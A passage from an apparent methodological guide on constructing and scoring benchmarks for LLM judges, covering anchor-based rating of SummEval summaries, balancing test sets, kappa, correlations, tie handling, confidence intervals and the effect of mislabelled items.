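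How the missing term is treated can change a label. Suppose a candidate beats all five anchors rated 3. Against the five rated 4, it wins four times and ties once. Against the five rated 5, it wins once, ties once and loses three times. The score for rating 4 is 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. If the missing term is left out, the score for rating 5 is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the candidate is labeled 4. Counting the missing term as 1 raises the score for rating 5 to 1.4, which changes the label to 5.

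Counting the missing neighbour's term as 1 seems better, because any summary would lose to an imaginary one rated 6. Leaving the term out limits the end ratings to a score of 1 while the others can reach 2, which pushes borderline texts away from the ends. For the two Topical-Chat aspects with only two levels, the choice makes no difference because both levels lack one neighbour. Anyone who reuses the method should look for the rule in the released code, or choose one and state it.

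#### What a rating means in the new set

The new ratings inherit the oddities of the old ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that SummEval's annotators assessed five summaries at once. An expert who saw a decent summary next to four bad ones may have rated it higher than they would have alone. Using five anchors per rating averages out some of this effect, but a 4 in the new set may still partly reflect how the anchors compared with the summaries shown beside them in 2020.

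The candidate and the anchor also usually summarise different articles. This hardly matters for fluency, but for relevance GPT-4o mini has to decide which summary covers its own article better, which would be an odd comparison even for a person. Using different articles also rules out some judges trained to compare two texts written from the same source. And because GPT-4o helped to choose the anchors and GPT-4o mini made the comparisons, the ratings may reflect those two models' biases, so they need to be checked against human judgments.

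### The balanced set and its cost

The rated set has 6,000 SummEval summaries, 15 for each combination of article and aspect. Hu and colleagues aimed for three summaries at each rating in every group of 15, and got as close to that as they could. Each aspect therefore has about 300 summaries rated 4, whereas fluency previously had only two. If a judge rates half of those 300 correctly, the margin of error on its accuracy is about six percentage points, or somewhat more because three summaries share an article. Topical-Chat has ten replies for each combination of conversation and aspect, which can't be divided evenly among three ratings.

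The costs cover both new SummEval sets, the rated one and the error series:

| Step | Model | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing good summaries | GPT-4o | 10,000 | $6 |
| Adding several errors at once (rated set) | o1 | 8,000 | $132 |
| Adding one error at a time (series) | o1 | 6,000 | $90 |
| Comparing candidates with anchors | GPT-4o mini | 1.3 million | $98 |
| Total | | | $326 |

The rated set accounts for about $230 of this, less than four cents per summary. PRIMEAPE's human comparisons cost more than four dollars each, but the two prices aren't directly comparable because PRIMEAPE's annotators gave new opinions, while Hu and colleagues extended existing ones. The table also leaves out the cost of GPT-4o's ratings of the original summaries, which the anchors depend on, and of the researchers' own time.

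The 1.3 million comparisons come to roughly 160 per candidate. Since each aspect has only 25 anchors, GPT-4o mini must have made many of the comparisons several times, which should reduce random errors. The 8,000 calls to o1 produced more candidates than the set needed, so Hu and colleagues could keep those that fitted best. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also removes texts that fall between two ratings, which are the hardest for a judge to rate.

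### Balancing more than the ratings

Equal numbers of texts at every rating don't help if the ratings correlate with another feature that can affect a judge's scores. Suppose most of a set's good texts are news summaries and most of its bad ones are medical answers. A judge that scores medical answers low regardless of quality will then look accurate. The same can happen with length, the best-known shortcut of this kind.

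**Position.** In pairwise tests, a judge that favours the first text has an unfair advantage if the better text usually comes first. Showing every pair in both orders removes this advantage but doubles the number of judgments. Hu and colleagues did this in their pairwise comparisons. If each pair can be shown in only one order, the better text should come first in half of the pairs, both overall and within each task and difficulty level. Otherwise, a judge's preference for the first text can look like skill at a particular task.

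**Ties.** The share of ties in PRIMEAPE differed so much between criteria that averaging over them mixes very different tests. An error series has no ties, but Hu and colleagues let judges answer that two summaries were equally good. GPT-4o was right only 40.1 percent of the time when it compared neighbouring summaries directly, but 66.9 percent when it scored them separately. The score below 50 percent suggests that it often declared a tie, which was reasonable given how small the differences were. A designer who allows ties should include some real ones and report the results on them separately.

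**Generating system.** A judge may recognise the weaker system instead of the worse text, which is why *JudgeBench* took both texts of each pair from one model. In a set with several systems, every system should contribute texts at every rating. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by basing all their texts on GPT-4o's summaries, but their set therefore can't show whether a judge favours one system's style over another's. For that reason, Collot and colleagues want any good test set to include responses from several models. Hu and colleagues' set may also allow a subtler shortcut. Its texts rated 5 have few or no added errors, so a judge could perhaps learn to tell GPT-4o's original prose from prose that o1 has edited.

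**Difficulty.** A designer can get almost any score by choosing which pairs to include. In the error series for SummEval, Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o was right on 74 percent of pairs when one summary had no added errors and the other had one. It was right on 87 percent with two errors against none, 99 percent with five against none, and 62 percent with 14 against 15.

The choice of pairs can also change which judge scores higher. When one text had no errors and the other had one, GPT-4o mini was right 87 percent of the time, 13 points better than GPT-4o. When the texts had 14 and 15 errors, it was right 49 percent of the time, 13 points worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini would therefore rank above GPT-4o on a set of mildly flawed texts but below it on a set of badly flawed ones.

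Difficulty is harder to balance than length or position because designers can't measure it directly from the text. A bad summary isn't necessarily hard to judge, and a low rating may come from a strict rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tries to separate difficulty from quality and strictness on SummEval, using a statistical model with separate terms for a summary's quality, each rater's strictness, the aspect, and the thresholds between adjacent ratings. It measures difficulty by how far the actual ratings depart from what those terms predict. The LLM ratings come from 17 open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the measure may reflect what is hard for small models. A designer can use such a measure to spread easy and hard items evenly across the ratings. Dropping the items that are hard for one judge would give that judge an unfair advantage.

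A test set can't be balanced on every property. Five ratings, three systems and four tasks already make 60 combinations, and 20 texts for each would require 1,200 texts, before accounting for length or difficulty. It makes sense to balance the properties that are likely to affect a judge's ratings and that tend to correlate with quality, assign the rest at random, and record all of them for every text.

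### Accuracy on a balanced set and in use

Real texts aren't balanced, so a judge's accuracy on a balanced set isn't the accuracy its users will get.

A judge that is right on 95 percent of good texts and 50 percent of bad ones scores 72.5 percent on a set with equal numbers of both. If 95 percent of the texts in a real service are good, the judge will be right on 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 50 = 92.75 percent of them, so the balanced score underestimates its accuracy there by about 20 points.

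But the higher number is a poor reason to use the judge, because calling every text good without reading any would be right 95 percent of the time. Among 1,000 texts from this service, 50 are bad. The judge finds 25 of them and wrongly flags about 48 good ones, so about a third of the texts it flags are bad. Whether that is useful depends on how much harm a missed bad text does, which neither 72.5 nor 92.75 percent measures.

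The solution is to report the accuracy for each rating separately. Anyone who knows the mix of ratings in their own texts can then multiply each accuracy by that rating's share and add up the results. Hu and colleagues publish the necessary figures for several judges from 2024 and earlier, pooled over the four SummEval aspects. The last two columns show the share of each rating in two different mixes:

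| Gold rating | GPT-4o correct | CompassJudger-32B correct | Balanced mix | Unanimous fluency mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 71.5% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 33.6% | 73.4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 56.7% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 21.7% | 57.0% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 20% | 96.6% |

With the balanced mix, CompassJudger gets 71 percent right and GPT-4o gets 51 percent. The order reverses with the fluency mix, where GPT-4o gets 96 percent and CompassJudger 93 percent. The judge that always answers 5 beats both on that mix, though it beats GPT-4o only slightly. GPT-4o is excellent at the ends of the scale but much too strict in the middle, where it gives 82 percent of the texts rated 3 a score of 2. This hardly affects its result on the fluency mix, which has very few texts in the middle.

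The ranking also reverses under weighted kappa. On the balanced set, CompassJudger averages 0.80 and GPT-4o 0.65. When kappa is recomputed from the same published figures for the fluency mix, GPT-4o scores about 0.8 and CompassJudger about 0.6. A judge that always answers 5 gets no credit under kappa, but the ranking of judges that do read the texts still depends on the mix. A benchmark should publish how often a judge gave each rating to texts with each gold rating, because kappa can't be calculated from the share of correct answers alone.

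The best argument for a balanced set, even for people who will never see balanced texts in practice, is that its results can be reweighted. With 300 texts at every rating, a user can estimate results for any mix of ratings. Reweighting works badly when the set itself is lopsided. If it has 1,150 texts rated 5 and two rated 4, the two are too few to reliably estimate results for a service whose texts are mostly fours.

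#### When the real mix is unknown

Users often run a judge to find out how many texts are good, but the judge's mistakes bias its count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge that is right on 90 percent of good texts and 70 percent of bad ones. Its count of good texts is too high if fewer than 75 percent of the texts are good, and too low if more than 75 percent are.

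They correct for this with a formula from 1978:

share of good texts = (share the judge calls good + accuracy on bad texts − 1) ÷ (accuracy on good texts + accuracy on bad texts − 1)

The judge from the earlier example is right on 95 percent of good texts and 50 percent of bad ones. If it labels 86 percent of a service's texts good, the corrected share of good texts is (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.45, or 80 percent. Dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any error in the judge's count, so a precise estimate requires many more texts when the judge is weak.

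The correction still holds when the labelled set used to estimate the two accuracies has a different mix of good and bad texts from the service. But Lee and colleagues show that equal numbers of each aren't always the best use of a labelling budget. They label a small pilot of, say, ten texts of each kind and then decide how to divide the rest. Suppose the judge with 90 percent accuracy on good texts and 70 percent on bad ones calls half of a service's texts good. The corrected share is then a third, and the margin of error given by their formula is smallest with about three bad texts for every good one. Bad texts are more common in that service and the judge makes more mistakes on them, so its accuracy on bad texts has to be estimated more precisely. This is good advice for someone with one judge and one service. A public benchmark has to serve users with different mixes, so equal numbers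 are a sensible default.

All these corrections assume that a judge catches the same share of bad texts in use as in the test set, which is doubtful when the set's flaws, unlike real ones, were made deliberately. Suppose the judge in the example catches only 20 percent of a service's bad texts instead of 50 percent. If 95 percent of the texts are good, its overall accuracy falls only from 92.75 to 91.25 percent, but it finds 10 of the 50 bad texts instead of 25. Weighting can't reveal this, because it only changes how much each rating counts. A user has to label some bad texts from the service and see how many of them the judge catches.

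## Scoring a judge on the finished set

Once the set is finished, the designer runs a judge on every item and reduces its verdicts to a number. Several standard measures can produce that number, and they often disagree. In the swimming-pool example, the four summaries had gold ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the judge scored them 4, 5, 2 and 2. Those four scores give all of these results:

| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
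|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 0% | How often does the judge give the gold rating? |
| Cohen's kappa | -0.14 | How often, beyond what chance would give? |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.38 | How close are its ratings to the gold ones? |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.74 | How well does it avoid large misses? |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | Do its scores rise with quality in a straight line? |
| Spearman correlation | 0.74 | Is its ranking of the texts close to the gold ranking? |
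| Kendall's tau-b | 0.55 | How far do correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones? |
| Pairwise accuracy, all pairs | 67% | How often does it order two texts correctly? |
| Adjacent pairwise accuracy | 33% | Can it tell neighbours in quality apart? |

### Accuracy and kappa

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. It suits pairs with one right answer, but on a rating scale, if the gold label is 5, a verdict of 4 counts as just as wrong as a 1. Accuracy can also be high for a judge that always gives the most common rating.

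Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It subtracts this expected agreement from the actual agreement, then divides by one minus the expected agreement. If the better text comes first in half of the pairs, guessing is right 50 percent of the time, so a judge with 85 percent accuracy has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Accuracy and kappa are comparable only if they cover the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report both for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, accuracy was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an accuracy of 84.9 percent and a kappa of 0.51. But with three equally common labels (A, B and tie), correcting 84.9 percent for chance gives about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because accuracy leaves out comparisons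 that people marked as ties, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, Gemini had an accuracy of 95.6 percent and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that correcting for chance gives.

Linear weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It compares the average distance between the judge's ratings and the gold ratings with the distance expected if the judge's ratings were shuffled among the texts. In the pool example, every rating is off by one point, so the average distance is 1. The expected distance after shuffling is 1.625, so kappa is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.625 = 0.38.

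Quadratic weights square the distances, so one miss of two levels counts as much as four misses of one level. They therefore penalize a judge only lightly for frequent small misses. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a quadratic kappa of 0.84 between an LLM judge and experts on a five-level score, although the two gave the same level only 66.7 percent of the time. Quadratic weights are fine if a one-level miss hardly matters, but otherwise linear weights are safer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses linear weights for ordered verdicts, on the grounds that confusing neighbouring classes is a smaller error than confusing opposite ones.

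### Correlation and order

Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the gold ratings. The numerator is the sum, over all texts, of the gold rating's difference from the gold average times the judge's difference from its own average, which is 5.75 in the example. The denominator is the square root of the product of two sums of squared differences, one for the gold ratings and one for the judge's scores. The correlation is therefore 5.75 ÷ √(8.75 × 6.75) = 0.75.

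Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks. The gold ranks are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the judge's are 3, 4, 1.5 and 1.5, because C and D share the two lowest places. The result is 0.74.

Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs the judge orders correctly with the number it reverses. The judge orders four of the six pairs correctly, reverses one and ties one, so the simplest version gives (4 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.50. Other versions treat the tie differently. Leaving it out gives 0.60, counting it as an error gives 0.33, and the widely used tau-b gives 0.55. A report of Kendall's tau is therefore incomplete unless it names the version.

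A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with the gold ratings without ever matching them. If it gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 to texts rated 5, 4, 3 and 2, all three correlations are 1, but accuracy is zero and linear weighted kappa is 0.33. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the average size of the judge's errors alongside the correlations. It also computes kappa on pass or fail alone, because a high correlation over the whole scale doesn't guarantee agreement on who passes. For scores that are averages rather than whole ratings, *DV-World* (2026) uses an intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's, falls when the judge is consistently too strict.

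Pearson correlation is also sensitive to outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which a single extreme point raises it to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82. A few terrible texts in a benchmark can raise a judge's correlation in a similar way, since almost any judge will score them low.

### One source at a time or the whole set

Correlations also depend on which texts are compared. Suppose two summaries of one article have gold ratings of 5 and 4, and two summaries of a harder article have 2 and 1. A judge scores them 4, 5, 1 and 2. Its Spearman correlation over all four texts is 0.60, because it scores both summaries of the first article above both summaries of the second. Within each article the correlation is -1, because the judge gives the worse summary the higher score.

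Anyone who uses a judge to choose between answers to the same prompt needs the correlation within each prompt, averaged over prompts. The correlation over the whole set is more relevant to filtering training data, where the judge's scores must be comparable across prompts. A third option is the correlation within each system's outputs, which tests whether the judge's scores identify the prompts a system handles well. The names for these options vary between papers, so a report is clearer if it gives the formula.

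### Matching the set to the measure

A designer has to choose the measure before building the set:

- Weighted kappa needs enough texts at every rating.
- Correlation within a source needs several targets per source, ideally of clearly different quality.
- Adjacent pairwise accuracy needs a sequence of targets in a reliable order, but no ratings.
- System-level correlation needs many systems, and a record of which one wrote each text.

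Hu and colleagues built separate sets for the first and third of these. On the original SummEval, they had to calculate weighted kappa from the unanimous ratings, which were unbalanced, and could only form sequences that went from one whole rating to the next. Telling a 2 from a 3 is much easier than spotting one added error, and all seven judges they tried were right at least 80 percent of the time.

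### How the measure changed the ranking of 16 judges

On the new sets, Hu and colleagues tested 16 judges in early 2025. Qwen-2.5-72B came first on coarse ratings and DeepSeek-V3 on fine ordering. These are the eight best judges by weighted kappa, averaged over SummEval and Topical-Chat:

| Judge | Weighted kappa | Rank | Adjacent pairwise accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.789 | 1 | 0.674 | 5 |
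| CompassJudger-32B | 0.759 | 2 | 0.667 | 7 |
| Themis-8B | 0.718 | 3 | 0.417 | 16 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.701 | 4 | 0.658 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.697 | 5 | 0.694 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.684 | 6 | 0.684 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.673 | 7 | 0.689 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.645 | 8 | 0.695 | 1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that rating and ordering are different abilities, and recommend choosing a judge by the ability the task requires. They would use kappa to choose a judge for selecting good training texts, and adjacent accuracy to choose one for labelling preference pairs.

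The advice is sensible, but the table exaggerates the difference between the two abilities. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.51 for all 16 judges and 0.77 without Themis, so Themis accounts for much of the disagreement. The scoring method also differed between the two tests. Kappa used each judge's most common rating from ten attempts on the original scale, while ordering used the average of ten scores, which the general-purpose judges gave from 1 to 10. A judge that uses the middle of a 5-point scale badly may do better with a 10-point scale and averaged scores, even if its ability is the same.

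### When a judge gives equal scores

Themis had the lowest ordering accuracy, at 41.7 percent. The formula requires the better text to have a strictly higher score, so ties count as errors and an accuracy below 50 percent isn't necessarily worse than guessing. A judge that picks whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random ties on 10 percent of the pairs and gets 45 percent right. On a scale from 1 to 5 it gets 40 percent right, and a judge that gives every text the same score gets none right.

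Ties are the most likely explanation for Themis's low score. On the SummEval series alone, it was right on 35.5 percent of neighbouring pairs. Without ties, it would have preferred the summary with the extra error almost two times out of three, which seems unlikely for a judge whose kappa on the rated summaries was 0.79. If it tied on half of the pairs and was right on 71 percent of the others, it would also score 35.5 percent. Hu and colleagues don't publish the number of ties, so this is a guess.

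Averaging ten scores breaks many ties, but only if the judge's scores vary between samples. A judge that gives both texts a 7 every time still ties, while one that varies between 7 and 8 can average 7.3 for one text and 7.6 for the other. The strict rule therefore penalises more consistent judges.

Giving half credit for a tie restores the 50 percent chance level. *RankJudge* does this when it turns separate scores for two conversations into a verdict. Half credit makes sense when one text is always better, as in an error series, but the resulting score doesn't distinguish an undecided judge from one that is often wrong. Reporting the shares of correct, tied and reversed pairs avoids this.

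#### Gold labels with ties

Sometimes two texts are equally good. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues used, up to 53 percent of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal human scores, mostly because neither had an error. Their small example shows how badly Kendall's tau can handle such ties. Six texts have gold scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. The second gets six wrong because it separates texts that are equally good. Tau-b is about the same for both (0.78 and 0.77), and three older versions of tau give the second metric a perfect score.

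Tau-b can also favor a metric that gives ties on hard sentences. If a metric gives all translations of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined for that sentence, and researchers usually leave it out of the average. MaTESe, which often gives ties, scored 0.281 on its 773 remaining sentences, while Metric-X scored 0.270 on its 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

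Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that counts a judge as right if it orders two texts correctly or correctly calls them equal. This would be unfair to judges with fine-grained scores, because they almost never give two texts exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each judge to maximize its accuracy.

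Suppose three summaries have gold ratings of 5, 5 and 3, and a judge's average scores are 8.2, 8.0 and 6.5. Without a threshold, the judge gets two of the three pairs right and misses the third because it scores the two equal summaries differently. With a threshold of 0.3, below which score differences count as ties, it gets all three right. With a threshold of 2, every pair counts as a tie and it gets only one right.

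The rank of GEMBA-GPT-4, an early LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 to score translations, depended heavily on the measure. For English to German, it ranked first of 18 metrics by tau-b, 15th by a version that counts its ties as errors, and sixth by calibrated accuracy. The best calibrated accuracy of any metric was 60.5 percent, only 7.1 points above the 53.4 percent for calling every pair a tie, so a report should include this baseline.

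Calibrating the tie threshold on the test set inflates every judge's score slightly, and a threshold from one dataset may not suit another. For Chinese-to-English translation, the best threshold for one year's data worked badly on the next year's, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23 to 41 percent. Calibration is also useless for an error series, because the gold labels contain no ties and a judge that calls two texts equal is always wrong.

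### Scoring against several annotators

All these measures need one gold label per item. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* instead asks whether a model represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members does. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compare the model's label and the left-out annotator's label with the labels of the others. Whichever agrees better wins the item, and if they agree equally well, both win.
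3. Calculate the share of items that each wins.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three people rate a summary 4, 4 and 3, and the model rates it 4. When the third person is left out, the model matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the model wins. When the first person is left out, the model and the first person each match one of the two remaining ratings, so both win.

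The allowance is smaller in practice than it sounds. Suppose the model wins 75 of 100 items, the annotator wins 80, and the allowance is 10 points. The model exceeds the required 70 percent, but with so few items the 5-point margin isn't statistically significant. To pass, the model would need to win slightly more items than the annotator, even before the correction for multiple tests.

To compare judges, the paper recommends averaging each judge's share of wins over the annotators. This average is easy to explain, but because ties count as wins, it is high for almost any judge that usually gives the most common label. Careless annotators also make the test easier to pass.

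A simpler check compares the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* does this with five experts. Its main figures give the judge an advantage, because they measure the judge's agreement with the experts' combined label but the experts' agreement with one another. It is fairer to compare the judge with individual experts. That agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, while agreement between experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91, depending on the pair and the question, so the judge still looks about as reliable as another expert.

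### Credit for the right reason

A judge can pick the better text by luck or for a bad reason, so *RankJudge* also requires it to name the flawed turn and the type of flaw. With two conversations of four turns each and seven types of flaw, a random guess has a 1 in 56 chance (1.8 percent) of being fully correct, compared with 50 percent for the verdict alone.

Requiring judges to name the type of flaw hardly changed their ranking. The ranking without this requirement had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the original, although the gaps between judges were smaller. The requirement was more useful for diagnosis, because it revealed that weak judges chose evasion for almost everything, the worst of them 42 percentage points too often. However, a judge that finds the flaw but names a closely related type gets no credit. A benchmark can avoid losing this information by publishing the results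 for verdict, turn and type separately as well as together.

### Rating judges and items together

Accuracy counts easy and hard items equally. The Bradley–Terry model, which many chatbot rankings use, can instead estimate judges' ability and items' difficulty together. *RankJudge* treats each verdict as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations, which the judge wins by being right. If the judge has strength *a* and the pair has strength *b*, the judge's chance of winning is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. These are then converted to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

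Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1,959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1,867. These ratings correspond to estimated chances of 93 and 89 percent of judging a pair rated 1,500 correctly. Pairs have higher ratings when their flaws are harder to find. The median rating was 1,525 for pairs in which the flaw was a missing request for clarification, but only 849 for those in which it was a made-up answer or an unnecessary refusal.

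If every judge has judged every pair, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by number of correct verdicts. Bradley–Terry is useful when some verdicts are missing, because it accounts for some judges having had harder pairs than others. The ranking from a random tenth of the verdicts had a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking, but only 0.79 for the biomedical pairs alone.

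An Elo rating has no meaning outside the set of judges and items that produced it. *RankJudge* drops pairs that every judge gets right or every judge gets wrong, because they don't help rank the judges. Readers therefore can't tell from a rating of 1,959 how often a judge is right, and also need its plain accuracy. The rating model also assumes that each pair is equally difficult for all judges, which fails if one judge is good at finance and another at biomedicine.

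### Error bars

A judge would score somewhat differently on a different sample of items. If the items are independent, the 95 percent margin of error for an accuracy *p* on *n* items is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). JudgeBench's two sets have 620 pairs in total, so a judge with 70 percent accuracy has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 620), or about 3.6 percentage points. Halving that margin would require four times as many pairs.

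#### Items that share a source

The formula is wrong for verdicts that depend on one another, such as those on summaries of the same article. It gives a margin of 2.4 points for a judge with 67 percent accuracy on the 1,500 adjacent pairs of one SummEval aspect. If the judge's success depended entirely on which of the 100 articles a pair came from, the margin would be 9.2 points.

A series of summaries can also make the true margin of error smaller than the formula gives. Each summary in the middle is paired with both a better neighbour and a worse one. If the judge scores it too high, it is more likely to get the pair with the better neighbour wrong and the pair with the worse neighbour right, so the errors partly cancel. For a judge that scores at random without ties, the true margin is 1.6 points, while the formula gives 2.5.

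Resampling accounts for both effects:

1. Draw 100 articles at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 15 pairs of each drawn article together, and calculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The same procedure works for kappa and the correlations. What to resample depends on the claim. *JudgeArena* resamples instructions to get an interval for agreement on single items, and chatbots to get one for the ranking of chatbots. The ranking intervals are very wide because there are only 20 chatbots. Gemma-4-31B's Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.72, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.91. The other prompted judges had correlations between 0.67 and 0.78 and similarly wide intervals, so the order of the judges is very weak evidence of which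 one ranks chatbots best.

#### Comparing two judges

When two judges have judged the same items, the comparison should use the confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy. Suppose judge A is right on 434 of 620 pairs and judge B on 410, a lead of 3.9 points. Their separate intervals overlap, but the margin of error on the difference depends on how often exactly one judge is right. If only A is right on 62 pairs and only B on 38, the margin is 3.1 points and A is probably better. If only A is right on 162 pairs and only B on 138, the margin is 5.5 points and the lead could easily be chance.

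If one judge's lead over another could be due to chance, that doesn't prove the two are equally good. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls two judges different if the 95 percent interval of their difference excludes zero, and equivalent if the 90 percent interval lies entirely within five points of zero. Any other result is inconclusive. The five-point margin is a matter of judgment, and ideally a designer sets it before seeing the results, which this paper did not do.

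When many judges are compared, some will look better than others by chance. Sixteen judges make 120 pairs, and if all the judges were equally good, about six pairs would still differ significantly at the 5 percent level. Standard corrections, such as Holm's, set stricter thresholds for individual comparisons.

Rankings of judges are often less precise than they look. Norman and colleagues rank 21 judges on MT-Bench by kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. With 2,391 comparisons, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, which grows once the calculation accounts for the comparisons coming from only 80 questions. The judges in fifth and fifteenth place are 0.03 apart. In the ranking by fine ordering, DeepSeek-V3 leads GPT-4o by 0.1 points, and the top four are within 1.1 points. Even if all 8,100 pairs were independent, each accuracy would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the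 data don't establish which of the four is best.

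## Checking that the labels are right

Error bars don't account for wrong gold labels, because a larger sample built in the same way would have the same share of them. Designers can check labels before release by comparing them with other evidence. After release, anyone with answers from enough judges can look for labels that differ from the best judges' answers.

### Checks before release

Hu and colleagues ran two checks on the rebuilt SummEval. The first looked at how the new summaries had done against the anchors used to rate them. Ideally, the outer percentages in each row would be close to 100 and the two in the middle would be equal:

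| Aspect | Beats anchors one rating lower | Beats equal anchors | Loses to equal anchors | Loses to anchors one rating higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 90.5% | 48.2% | 43.7% | 93.7% |
| Consistency | 88.1% | 46.4% | 45.0% | 90.2% |
| Fluency | 83.9% | 47.2% | 44.5% | 96.1% |
| Relevance | 97.0% | 39.0% | 54.4% | 94.4% |

The results are roughly as they should be, except that the relevance summaries are somewhat worse than anchors with the same rating. The mismatch is larger in Topical-Chat. When judged on how well they used a given fact, new replies lost 68.5 percent of their comparisons with equally rated anchors and won 25.5 percent, so the same rating means lower quality in the new set than in the old one.

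A good result on this check was almost guaranteed, though, because each summary had received the rating that best fitted these same comparisons. GPT-4o mini made the comparisons, so the table shows that the ratings fit its verdicts, but not that the verdicts are right. Hu and colleagues tested the verdicts separately on pairs of anchors with different ratings, and GPT-4o mini ordered 93.4 percent of the pairs correctly. But they had chosen anchors on which the experts and GPT-4o agreed, which leaves out many doubtful cases.

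In the second check, two human annotators matched the labels of 200 items 84.5 percent of the time. That figure combines results from four aspects and from two tasks of very different difficulty, since a random guess is right 20 percent of the time on ratings and 50 percent on pairs of neighbouring summaries. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other, which would have given some idea of how many mismatches were the annotators' own mistakes.

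A match on ratings anywhere near 84.5 percent would be surprisingly high, because all three of SummEval's original experts agreed on coherence for only 200 of 1,600 summaries. Perhaps summaries with deliberately added errors are easier to rate than real ones.

### How wrong labels limit a score

Suppose a benchmark consists of pairs, and a share *e* of its labels name the wrong text. A judge picks the truly better text with probability *p*, whether or not the label is right. On a correctly labelled pair, the judge gets credit when it is right. On a wrongly labelled pair, it gets credit when it is wrong. Adding the two cases gives its score:

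observed accuracy = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

With 10 percent of the labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 90 percent, a judge that is right 95 percent of the time scores 86 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 82 percent. In general, if a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, scores are capped at 1 − *e* and the gaps between judges are multiplied by 1 − 2*e*.

The shrinking is mild, but label errors cause a worse problem near the cap. A judge that scores 88 percent on this set is right on 97.5 percent of the pairs. Of the 12 points it loses, almost 10 come from pairs where the judge was right and the label was wrong. Anyone who studies the judge's apparent errors to find its weaknesses will therefore mostly be looking at mislabeled pairs.

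The ranking can also reverse, because real judges don't agree with wrong labels at random. For example, if 100 of 1,000 pairs are wrongly labelled, two judges might each get 882 of the other 900 right. Judge A agrees with only two of the wrong labels, while Judge B agrees with 30 because it favours long answers, as the labellers did. B then scores higher than A, 91.2 percent to 88.4 percent, even though it is right on fewer of the 1,000 pairs, 95.2 percent to A's 98.0 percent. B's score also exceeds the cap of 90 percent, which a judge can do only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

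Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that about 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K were faulty. Most models do very well on this set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before other researchers revised the set, and second afterwards.

The formula changes slightly for other kinds of items. With four options, a judge that picks a wrong answer on a mislabelled item usually won't match the label either, but the cap is still 1 − *e*. If an item has two equally good answers, even a perfect judge has to guess which one the designer chose, so in a set of pairs it loses half a point on average for each such item.

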